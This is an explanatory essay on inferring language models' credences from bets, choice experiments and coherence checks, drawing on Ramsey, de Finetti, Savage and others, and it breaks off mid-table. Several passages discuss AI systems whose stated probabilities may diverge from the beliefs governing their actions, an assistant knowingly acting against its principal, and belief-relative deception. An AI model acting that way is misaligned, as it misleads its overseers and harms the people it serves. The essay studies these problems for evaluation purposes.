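# Inferring language model credences from betting behavior and logical consistency checks

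## Credences, and why judging an AI system's alignment can depend on them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident that a train will arrive on time has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Psychologists and economists have long tried to measure people's credences by asking for them and by observing which bets people accept. Researchers now try the same with large language models, which are neural networks that take text as input and compute the probability that each word or word fragment in their vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so, increasingly, do software agents that act on a user's behalf. Whether such a model has credences at all is an open question in philosophy. The question also matters in practice, because someone who hands a decision to an AI system will want to know afterwards whether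 it decided well for them, and the answer can depend on the system's credences about the possible outcomes.

### Credence and expected utility

A credence measures how strongly someone believes something, which is different from a belief about chances. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with the belief that Paris is in France. Having a credence of 0.99 in it means believing it very firmly, whereas hardly anyone believes that Paris has a 99% chance of being in France. The higher the credence, the harder it is for new evidence to dislodge the belief. Rational credences also have to fit together, a norm called probabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces it with three possibilities of which exactly one must hold. The credences in them should be non-negative and sum to 1.

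To guide action, credences need utilities beside them, numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome would be. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(act) = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

Each P here is the probability of the outcome, supposing the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If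 the walker's credence in rain were 0.4, leaving it would have an expected utility of 6 and would be the better act. The better act changes at a credence of 0.5, which is the decision threshold in this case, meaning the probability above which one act becomes better than another, given the payoffs.

The formula does not specify which probabilities to use. They can be the agent's own credences, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, and the verdict on the same act can depend on which are used.

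### One act, two credences

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a company's servers and a software update is due. Postponing the update costs the company 10. Installing it costs nothing if it works and 100 if it fails. Given a credence of p that the update will fail, the expected cost of installing it is 100p, so postponing is better whenever p exceeds 0.1. The assistant installs the update, it fails, and the company loses 100.

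If the assistant's credence in failure was 0.05, it expected going ahead to cost 5 and waiting to cost 10, so it chose the better act for the company as far as it could tell. If its credence was 0.4, it expected going ahead to cost 40 and did so anyway, which was a disservice to its principal, the person or group that an AI system is there to serve. The command, its timing and its result are the same in both cases.

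An AI system shows belief-relative alignment when it does what would be best for its principal according to its own credences, whether or not these are accurate. The assistant meets this standard if its credence was 0.05 but not if it was 0.4, and in the second case it would have fallen short just as badly if the update had gone smoothly.

The phrase adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between several senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs were true, and in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that what the evidence supports were true. *not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of someone who takes candy from a baby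 for fun, unaware that the candy is poisonous. Taking the candy saves the child's life, but the person still deserves criticism.

Going ahead with the update was a mistake judged by the facts, whatever the assistant believed. Whether it was a mistake judged by the evidence depends on what evidence the assistant had. If the supplier had reported failures on three in ten similar machines, a credence of 0.05 was careless, and going ahead was an honest error. Parfit's wording is for beliefs that are either true or false, and no fact about the world makes a credence of 0.4 true. To fit such cases, it has to be changed to compare expected utilities instead of asking what would be right if the belief were true.

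*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reaches part of the same conclusion by a different argument. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, so a harmful outcome alone cannot show that a system is misaligned. Großmann draws on negligence law, under which an action is judged by what was knowable at the time. This standard is closer to Parfit's evidence-relative sense, and the careless assistant would be at fault under it, even though belief-relative alignment excuses that assistant.

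One reason to judge an AI system's alignment relative to its credences is that failures caused by mistaken beliefs need different fixes from failures caused by misaligned preferences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent that neglects to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or its preferences may weigh against burdening the patient, and a developer who cannot tell which will not know what to fix. Some kinds of misconduct also depend on what the system believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) mentions deception as an example. A false statement is deceptive in the ordinary sense only if the speaker did not believe it.

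Belief-relative alignment is not enough reason to trust a system with decisions, however. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's values and the accuracy of its beliefs as separate quantities, and shows that a principal can sometimes do better with an accurate agent whose values are somewhat off. In the paper's simplest example, the agent and the principal have the same values. The principal thinks two states are equally likely and must bet on one, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, so either bet has an expected payoff of 0. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to the first state when that state is the actual one, and 0.9 to the second when that is. It therefore always bets correctly, so the principal can expect 1 by delegating to it, and would expect less from an agent with the same values but worse credences.

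### What an observer can see

An observer has to infer a language model's credences from the probability it outputs when prompted for one, the probabilities it computes for its next token (a word or word fragment), or the choices it makes. Any procedure for getting a probability from one of these sources counts as elicitation.

Stated probabilities are the easiest to get. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical prompt. After the model answers a question, a second message tells it to give the probability that its guess is correct, as a bare number between 0 and 1, which a script then extracts. But the model produces that number the same way it produces any other text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a model ordinarily picks each token at random, weighted by its token probabilities,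 so a reply of "75%" is one of several it might have given. An experimenter can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the reply may still only imitate how a suitably confident person would write. Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, could also lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions.

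To measure a token probability, the experimenter asks a yes-or-no question and looks up the probabilities that the model computed for the first word of its reply. Suppose that after "Will the update fail?" the model gives 0.60 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and 0.25 to everything else. Researchers commonly divide the probability of "yes" by the sum for "yes" and "no", which gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* does this with "True" and "False". Some researchers instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but for one-word answers under plain random sampling, each answer's share of the replies approaches its token probability.

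These are probabilities of words, whereas a credence concerns a proposition, the thing that a sentence means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls propositions semantic objects and sentences syntactic ones. Hofweber and colleagues think that credences can still be defined from word probabilities. They propose dividing the probability of all the ways of assenting by the probability of all the ways of assenting or dissenting, ignoring evasive replies. Keeling and Street reject nearly the same formula because a model may also give some probability to "probably" or "unsure", which are good answers, and there is no obvious way to combine 12% for "probably" with 70% for "yes". Hofweber and colleagues leave hedged answers out on purpose, so that one can still ask whether a model writes "I am certain" only when its credence is high. That seems a fair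 reply, but it does not address another objection from Keeling and Street, that token probabilities shift when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. The definition also fails, as its proponents accept, for a model that has learned to lie.

The probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting the user controls. The model computes a raw score for each token, divides the scores by the temperature, and then converts the results into probabilities. If the 0.8 above came from a temperature of 1, the same scores would give 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary. Even at that value, it is unclear what the scores express. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scores that track the evidence for an answer from scores that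 reflect only a heuristic, and a large gap between two answers' scores could occur in either case.

To obtain choices, an experimenter describes a decision and records what the model does. Smolin and Wilder use several framings, which word a decision differently without changing its payoffs or evidence. A model may be told to act if the probability of an event exceeds one third, that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet at 2:1 odds, which wins 2 if the event occurs and loses 1 if it does not. For an agent that maximises expected utility, these are the same decision, because 2p is greater than 1 − p exactly when p is greater than one third. A choice still shows only which side of the threshold the model's credence is on, and even that inference depends on which payoffs the model uses. An assistant that counted a failed update as a loss of 20, when the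 company stood to lose 100, would go ahead with a credence of 0.4 because it would expect a better result than from waiting.

Philosophers also disagree about what choices could, at best, establish about credences. Mentalists think a credence is a real state of mind that helps to cause behaviour, and they treat choices as evidence of it. For behaviourists, whose view is common in economics, a credence is a construct derived from a pattern of preferences that meets certain axioms. Even behaviourists need the whole pattern to derive a credence, so a single decision to install an update is not a credence on either view.

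### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

Probabilities can be accurate, calibrated or coherent, and these properties are easy to confuse. They are accurate if they are close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones; a common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared distance from those values. They are calibrated if they match how often the propositions are true, so that 80% of those given a probability of 0.8 are true. They are coherent if they obey the probability axioms, which means that a single distribution fits them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number, which is incoherent however the die lands.

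Suppose 20 out of 100 updates fail. Before each update, four assistants answer separate questions about how likely it is to fail and how likely it is to succeed.

| Assistant | Probability of failure | Probability of success | Average squared error | Calibrated | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 every time | 0.8 every time | 0.16 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.9 for the 20 that fail, 0.1 for the rest | 0.1 for the 20 that fail, 0.9 for the rest | 0.01 | no | yes |
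| C | 0.9 every time | 0.1 every time | 0.65 | no | yes |
| D | 0.2 every time | 1 for 60 that succeed, 0.5 for the other 40 | 0.13 | yes | no |

B is far more accurate than A but worse calibrated, because every update it rated at 0.9 failed, and only nine in ten would have failed if it were calibrated. C is perfectly coherent but very inaccurate. D is calibrated on each question separately, since all 60 updates it was sure of succeeded, and so did half of the other 40. But its two answers about the same update add up to 1.2 or 0.7, which no probability distribution allows. D is still slightly more accurate than A.

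Belief-relative alignment requires that the credence under discussion be the one that governs the decision. Yamin and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate question from how good the stated numbers are. The credence need not be accurate or calibrated, since an agent can hold poor credences in good faith. Coherence matters more, because an expected utility calculation needs one probability for each outcome. If an assistant put failure at 0.05 and success at 0.6, the second figure would imply a 0.4 chance of failure, so its credences would fall on both sides of the 0.1 threshold. But two probabilities are easy to make sum to 1, so this kind of coherence proves little, as C's answers show.

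Investigators have two main methods for inferring a model's credences from its outputs. They can offer it bets, or decisions with known payoffs, and work out which credence would explain its choices. They can also run consistency checks, asking the model logically related questions and testing whether its answers are related as logic requires. The Dutch book connects the two methods. It is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose it money whatever happens.

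## Measuring belief by the bets an agent accepts

Someone who turns down a bet may think the event unlikely, or may not care about the prize. An observer who knows neither the person's credences nor their utilities needs a way to hold one fixed while measuring the other. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey found a way in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published posthumously in 1931. At about the same time, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a simpler method that uses money as a measure of utility. Experiments that offer bets to language models are based on these two methods and share many of their difficulties.

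### Ramsey's method

Ramsey held that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory* that Ramsey first considered measuring a belief by the feeling of conviction that comes with it, but rejected this because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. People eat bread without hesitation, for example, but have no strong feeling that it is nourishing. Ramsey also assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility by their own credences.

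His method starts with a proposition for which an observer can find the agent's credence without knowing any utilities. The proposition has to be ethically neutral, which means that the agent does not care for its own sake whether it is true. For most people, a coin landing heads qualifies and a relative recovering from an illness does not. Suppose a person prefers a weekend in the mountains to a weekend at home. The observer offers two deals: the mountains if the coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, or the reverse. If the person has no preference between the deals, their credence in heads must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the derivation. With b for the credence in heads, and M and H for the utilities of the mountains and home, indifference means that

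b × M + (1 − b) × H = b × H + (1 − b) × M

This simplifies to (2b − 1) × (M − H) = 0, and since M and H differ, b is 0.5. The observer needs to know that the person prefers one weekend to the other, but not by how much.

The observer can then use the coin to build a scale of utilities. Let home have a utility of 0 and the mountains 100. If the person is indifferent between a certain weekend at a lake and a deal that gives the mountains on heads and home on tails, the lake has a utility of 50. If they are indifferent between a certain day trip and a deal that gives the lake on heads and home on tails, the day trip has a utility of 25. The observer can keep halving the intervals as long as there are outcomes that fall at the midpoints. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples of the same kind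 of scale.

With this scale, the observer can measure the person's credence in any other proposition p. They look for an outcome worth A that the person finds exactly as good as a deal giving an outcome worth B if p is true and one worth C if it is false. Then A equals the credence times B plus one minus the credence times C, and so

credence in p = (A − C) / (B − C)

Suppose an observer sets the utility of staying home at 0 and of going to the mountains at 100, and the person's utility for the day trip comes out at 25. If the person is indifferent between the day trip for certain and a deal that gives the mountains if the local football team wins its next match and home if it does not, their credence in a win is (25 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.25. The choice of scale does not affect this result. If the observer had set home at 10 and the mountains at 210, the day trip would have come out at 60,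 and the credence would still be (60 − 10) / (210 − 10) = 0.25.

The inferred credence must also be the same whichever outcomes the observer uses. Suppose a person values the lake at 50 and home at 0, and another bet implies that their credence is 0.25. They should then value "the lake if the team wins, home if not" at 12.5. If they valued it at 20, the formula would give 0.4, and no single credence would fit both choices, so the observer could tell that the method's assumptions had failed.

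The proposition p may not be neutral. If the person supports the team, a weekend in the mountains may be worth more to them after a win than after a defeat. Economists call this state-dependent utility. The observer then has to place "mountains and a win" on the scale as a separate outcome. Philosophers have also doubted whether any proposition is perfectly neutral, and Elliott rebuilds the theory without that notion in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*.

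### De Finetti's prices

De Finetti's method defines an agent's credence in an event as the price at which the agent will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. The method needs no scale of utilities. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain expects the ticket to pay 0.3 on average, so they expect to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the procedure to weighing something on a balance, because the credence is the one price at which the agent has no preference between buying, selling and doing neither. De Finetti also proved that an agent whose prices break the probability axioms will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

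In Gillies's version, the agent names a price before learning whether it will buy or sell. An agent that knew its role in advance would name a low price to buy or a high price to sell. Gillies compares this to asking a share dealer for a quote without revealing whether one wants to buy or sell.

However, hiding the direction of the bet gives an agent a reason to name its true credence only if it thinks the other party will pick the direction that is worse for it. An agent with credence x that names a price q expects to gain x − q per ticket as a buyer and to lose the same amount as a seller. If a coin toss decides the direction, these cancel, and the agent expects to break even whatever price it names.

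De Finetti himself came to worry about strategy. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he decided that the presence of a bookmaker turns the measurement into a game, in which the agent may have reasons to announce a false probability. His later method has no bookmaker. It uses a variant of the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared error: the agent names a number q and pays (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it does not. For an agent with credence x, the expected penalty is

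x(1 − q)² + (1 − x)q² = x(1 − x) + (q − x)²

which is smallest when q equals x. With a credence of 0.3, naming 0.3 costs 0.21 on average and naming 0.5 costs 0.25.

Both methods give the wrong credence if the agent does not value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose an agent owns nothing except a ticket that pays 100 if an event occurs. Its credence in the event is 0.3, and its utility for a sum of money is the square root of that sum. The ticket's expected utility is 0.3 × √100 = 3, which is also the utility of 9 for certain, so the agent will sell the ticket for anything over 9. An observer who divides 9 by the payout of 100 would infer a credence of 0.09. Ramsey's formula uses utilities instead of money and gives the correct credence, (3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3.

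De Finetti's method can also overestimate a credence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone with £1.50 who needs £1.70 for the bus and must otherwise walk home for 50 minutes in the rain. It makes sense for them to stake the £1.50 on a coin toss that pays £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. By de Finetti's method, their credence in heads would be at least 0.88.

Keeping the stakes small reduces the error. If the agent with the square-root utilities had savings of 10,000, it would pay about 29.95 for the ticket, and the error would hardly matter. Ramsey objected that small stakes introduce another distortion, people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies replies that an experimenter can usually find a sum large enough to make someone think but too small to hurt them, especially if that person is willing to cooperate. De Finetti had his students and the porter name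 prices on Italian football matches, and the porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

### Objections to betting as measurement

Some bets change the credence they are meant to measure. Someone who is confident that they will buy no bets today should still not pay 0.95 for a ticket that pays 1 if they buy none, because buying the ticket makes it worthless. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, trace such cases to a difference between an agent's credence in a proposition and its credence that the proposition would hold if the agent bet on it. High stakes can have a similar effect. A person who is sure that they locked the front door may begin to doubt it when asked to stake their savings on it. The offer can also be evidence, since a stranger who proposes 19 to 1 against a horse may well have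 information about the horse.

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing events that the agent cannot influence, keeping the stakes modest, and setting the price at random so that the offer carries no information. These precautions do not show that a credence simply is a betting price. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls that view indefensible. Although de Finetti spoke of an "operational definition" of probability, Berkovitz argues that he never held the view. De Finetti described betting as a way to observe existing opinions, and his worries about strategy and the value of money would make no sense if the price were the credence by definition.

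This seems to be the right reply to most of the objections. A thermometer slightly warms or cools the water it is in, and people use it anyway. But the comparison assumes that the agent had a credence before anyone offered the bet. Berkovitz points out that people may have no opinion about an event until a bet on it prompts them to reason about it. A language model is always in this position when asked about a patient it has never come across.

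Some propositions never resolve. A ticket that pays if a universal scientific law is true can never pay, because observations can refute the law but never establish it. Even someone certain of the law should therefore pay nothing for the ticket. Gillies accepts that betting cannot measure such beliefs. De Finetti went further and assigned probabilities only to events that someone can verify, though he left open how direct the verification must be. One can bet that the law will survive the next thousand tests, but that bet measures a different credence. Bets also cannot measure an agent's credence that a patient who received a treatment would have recovered without it.

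People may also dislike gambling. Ramsey answered that everyone gambles all the time. In his example, a person who goes to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if their credence were too low. An experimenter can therefore replace the wager with an ordinary decision that has the same structure. But ordinary decisions have no stated payoffs, so the experimenter has to find out how much missing the train matters to the traveller.

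### Finding a language model's switching price

To adapt the method to a language model, an experimenter describes an event, offers a bet on it, and varies the odds until the model's choice changes. Smolin and Wilder use bets that gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event occurs and lose 1 point if it does not, so the credence above which a model should accept is 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. A model that accepts at 9 and 19 but declines at 2 and 4 has a credence between 10% and 20%, if it chooses by expected points.

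Varying the price of a bet gives a finer measurement. The experimenter can offer a ticket that pays 100 points at a price of 50, then at 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven offers narrow it to less than one point. But a model's replies are partly random, so it may accept an offer once and decline it the next time, and one stray answer would confine all the later offers to the wrong range. It is safer to fix a set of prices in advance and make each offer many times.

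Each offer needs a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the earlier offers. A model that can see that it bought the ticket at 30 may buy it at 25 merely to be consistent. Similarly, reporting a belief can change a person's later choices. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by eliciting a model's probabilities and actions in separate contexts, which isn't possible with human subjects because they can't fully forget the previous question.

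Suppose that an experimenter offers the ticket 50 times at each of five prices, with these results:

| Price in points | Times the model buys | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 96% |
| 20 | 41 | 82% |
| 30 | 27 | 54% |
| 40 | 11 | 22% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% |

The share of replies in which the model buys the ticket passes one half at a price of about 31. On the simplest reading, this switching price means the model's credence is 0.31. With 50 replies per price, the standard error of the switching price is about 2 points. Buying 54% of the time at a price of 30 suggests that the ticket is worth slightly more than 30 to the model, not that its credence is 0.54. The more steeply the share falls as the price rises, the more closely the model's choices depend on the price. An exact maximiser of expected points would buy every time below its switching price and never above it.

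The source of the randomness determines whether the halfway point is also the point of indifference. Yamin and colleagues define a broad class of nearly rational agents, whose choices are random but favor the better act. In the best-known case, the logit model, the log odds of buying are proportional to the expected gain, so the agent buys half the time when it expects to break even. But the class also includes agents that balance expected utility against staying close to a default policy, as many fine-tuning procedures for language models do.

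Suppose a model buys only one time in five when it expects no gain, and its log odds of buying rise by 1 for every 7 points of expected gain. It will buy half the time only when it expects to gain about 10 points, so the switch at 31 in the table would indicate a credence of about 0.41. Asking the model to sell the same ticket can reveal this reluctance. If it is equally reluctant to sell, it will switch at about 51, and the midpoint between 31 and 51 is the better estimate. The order of the options can also distort the estimate. In Smolin and Wilder's kidney disease prompt, accepting the bet is option A, so a habit of picking the first option would look like a higher credence.

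If the model reasons before it chooses, its reasoning will differ between fresh contexts and may lead to different credences. The model may have bought at a price of 30 in 27 conversations because it had settled on a credence above 0.3, and refused in 23 because it had settled on a lower one. The switching price would then be the median of many credences, none of which need be 0.31. That median is good enough for predicting what the model will usually do, but it is less useful for judging a single decision, such as installing one software update, which depends on the model's credence in that conversation.

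### What a hypothetical payoff can mean to a model

A language model can't spend points it wins in a prompt the way a person can spend £100. Its parameters stay the same whatever it scores, and usually nobody tells it the result. De Finetti set aside events that nobody can verify because bets on them are never settled, and in this sense a hypothetical bet is never settled either. Yamin and colleagues note that studies of people can usually assume that more money is better. They consider it much harder to justify assuming any particular utility for a language model, and difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

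Stated payoffs can still influence a model's choices, even if it does not want the points. Developers train models to do what users ask, and a prompt that lists gains and losses implies that the user wants the option with the better expected score. The model may therefore treat the payoffs as an instruction, much like a stated threshold. Alternatively, it may write what a sensible person would write if offered the bet, including the caution about gambling that such people often express. Its choice would then depend on that imagined person's attitude to risk as well as on any credence.

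Smolin and Wilder's prompt asks whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, which makes the model an adviser and leaves it unclear who would receive the points. A model playing a careful doctor might advise against any bet about a patient's kidneys, whatever the odds. Weaker models in the study often need a higher credence to act when the decision is framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder do not say whether this is irrational, since risk aversion could also explain it.

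An experimenter can try to settle the matter by instructing the model to maximise its expected points. The instruction should say "expected" because a model that maximised its chance of finishing above zero would accept every bet, since declining always leaves it at zero. If the model follows the instruction, its utilities are the points, the square-root problem disappears, and the switching price equals the credence. If it doesn't, the experimenter may mistake its reluctance to bet for a low credence.

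One way to check whether a model maximises expected points is to offer it bets with known chances. A ticket that pays 100 points if a fair die lands on six is worth about 17 points, so a model that won't pay more than 10 for it is not maximising expected points. Passing this test is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model could handle the die bet like a textbook exercise and still refuse favourable bets about a patient.

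A different problem arises when a capable model follows the betting instructions explicitly. It may write in its reasoning that the patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease, that the bet is worth accepting above 10%, and that it should therefore accept. Smolin and Wilder's prompts allow this because they ask for reasoning before the choice. The bet then measures a probability the model has just stated. If that probability matches the one it states in another context, the experimenter has learned that the model gives similar numbers twice, but not whether the model would act on the same number if nobody mentioned odds. Asking for an immediate choice removes the written estimate, but a model may handle the odds worse without it.

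The instruction is still worth giving. Someone who works out the odds before betting is acting on a belief, and an assistant told that the penalty is 100 for a failed update and 10 for a postponement should reason the same way. It also doesn't matter, on one reading of Ramsey, whether the model cares about points. Ramsey gave up the psychological interpretation of his theory in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that view, points can serve as a model's utilities if its choices over many different bets fit them.

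But this covers only decisions where someone has supplied the payoffs. An assistant that decides on its own whether to install an update has to weigh an outage against a delay, and telling it to maximise points does not show how it does so.

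## Separating what a model believes from what it wants

A model that pays up to 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if a patient is ill seems to have a credence of 0.5 in the illness. But its credence could also be 0.2 if money is worth four times as much to the model when the patient is ill, perhaps because it could then pay for treatment. If treatment is justified only when the probability of illness is above 0.3, it would be justified at a credence of 0.5 but not at 0.2.

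### Many explanations for one price

Let p be the model's credence that the patient is ill, and let k be how many times as much a point is worth to it in that case as when the patient is healthy. Someone who buys the ticket at price q gains 1 − q if the patient is ill and loses q otherwise. The model has no preference between buying and declining when p × k × (1 − q) equals (1 − p) × q, so its highest price is

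q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and k = 4, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. A credence of 0.1 with k = 9 gives the same price, and so does a credence of 0.8 with k = 0.25. When both are converted to odds, p / (1 − p), the price is k times the credence.

Collecting more choices does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, the sum of P(state) × U(state, outcome) over all possible states of the world. A second agent has different probabilities Q, which assign zero probability to the same states, and its utilities in each state are the first agent's multiplied by P(state) / Q(state). The Q's cancel, so every act has the same expected utility for both agents, and they make the same choices despite having different beliefs and values.

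### State-dependent utility

The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have avoided this problem in 1954 with axioms under which an agent's preferences determine a single set of credences. His result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987) challenged this assumption with the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses a version in which the husband, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon, and his wife wants his expert opinion on an operation that will either cure or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result, but money may not be worth the same to him if she dies.

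Some cases of this kind can be detected because they violate Savage's axioms. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of dying, and that his utility for a sum of money would be the sum itself if she lived and its square root if she died. He can bet on her death or on an event to which he gives a probability of 0.1 and which can occur only if she lives. For a prize of 100, the bet on the unlikely event has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death has 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he prefers the unlikely event. For a prize of 9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers to bet on her death. This violates Savage's requirement that the size of the prize should not affect which event an agent would rather bet on.

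If his wife's death merely made every pound worth a quarter as much to Mr. Smith, his preference would never reverse. Baccelli points out that the requirement allows the utilities in one state to be a positive rescaling of those in another. Mr. Smith would therefore satisfy the axioms, and the decision theorist would conclude that he put her chance of dying at 0.2. In an extreme case, an expert on a foreign election loathes one candidate so much that money would be worthless to her if he won. She expects him to win but would pay nothing for a bet on him.

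It can also be unclear which prizes have a constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about exchange rates. In a simple version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If dollars have a constant value, the agent's credences are 0.5 and 0.5. But if yen have a constant value, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in the second case, so the same preferences imply credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Points offered in a prompt may not have a constant value either.

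Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that preferences over ordinary acts don't determine a unique set of probabilities when utility depends on events, and they look for another way to single one out. One remedy, which Baccelli traces to their work, is to add preferences that go beyond possible choices, such as what Mr. Smith would prefer if his wife's chance of survival were a stipulated number. He cannot choose her chance of survival, so the observer has to rely on what he says about hypothetical cases. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond possible choices in this way.

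An experimenter can easily put such hypothetical cases to a language model. Suppose the experimenter stipulates that a patient has exactly a 50% chance of being ill, and the model pays up to 0.80 for the ticket. The odds implied by the price are 4 and the stipulated odds are 1, so k is 4. If the model pays up to 0.50 for the same ticket on a patient whose probability of illness is not given, the price implies odds of 1. Dividing by k gives odds of 1/4, so the model's credence is 0.2. This inference is valid only if the model accepts the stipulated probability and stating it does not change k.

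### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

An agent that may not be rational is even harder to interpret. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and false beliefs. Given a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. An assistant that always installs updates may want to install them and plan well, want to avoid them but act against its own goal, or want nothing and install them by reflex.

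Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so any explanation of the behaviour contains a description of it. An absurd explanation needs little more than that description. For example, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and add a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. No sensible explanation can be much simpler than this one. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward also adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish between a doctor who wants patients to recover and a doctor who wants them to die but always does the opposite of what would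 kill them.

The proof requires a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than absurd ones. They support this with informal arguments, such as that an account of human behaviour has to include many detailed biases. Even without the conjecture, the sign reversal shows that an observer needs assumptions that cannot be derived from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think people share such assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what others want.

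### Assumptions that narrow the choice

If a model follows an instruction to maximise expected points, k is 1. Bets on dice cannot confirm this, because a model may value points equally however a die lands and still give extra weight to outcomes in which a patient is ill. The experimenter should also specify the probability of an illness and offer bets on it.

Varying the prize while keeping the event fixed can reveal a change in the shape of the utility function, as it did for Mr. Smith's square-root utility, but not a change in its scale. For example, a model with a credence of 0.2 and k = 4 will pay half the payout whether the payout is 1, 10 or 100.

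Another option is to assume that the model's utilities do not depend on the evidence. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues let utility depend on the act and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's notes. Otherwise, one could explain any behaviour without attributing beliefs about illness to the model, by giving a utility of 1 to whatever it does after reading each set of notes.

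The restriction makes k the same for every patient, so an observer can rank the patients and compare the model's odds of illness for them without knowing k. Suppose a model pays up to 0.50 for the ticket on one patient and 0.20 for the ticket on another. These prices imply odds of 1 and 0.25, so the model's odds of illness are four times as high for the first patient, whatever k is. The observer still needs k to find the credences themselves, which are 0.5 and 0.2 if k is 1, but about 0.2 and 0.06 if k is 4. The assumption that k is constant may also be false, since a model might consider a missed illness worse in a child than in an adult, and the patient's age is part of the evidence.

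### Testing whether any beliefs and values fit

Before trying to identify a model's beliefs and values, an observer can check whether any combination of the two would explain its choices. Checking Savage's axioms in full would require the model's preferences over every possible act, which nobody can collect. In 2015 the economists Echenique and Saito found a test that needs only a finite set of choices, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes applying it to language models.

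The experimenter gives the model a budget to divide between tickets that pay 1 in different states, and repeats this with other prices and budgets. Suppose that the model makes these choices, with a budget of 50 each time:

| Round | Price of "ill" ticket | Price of "healthy" ticket | "Ill" tickets bought | "Healthy" tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
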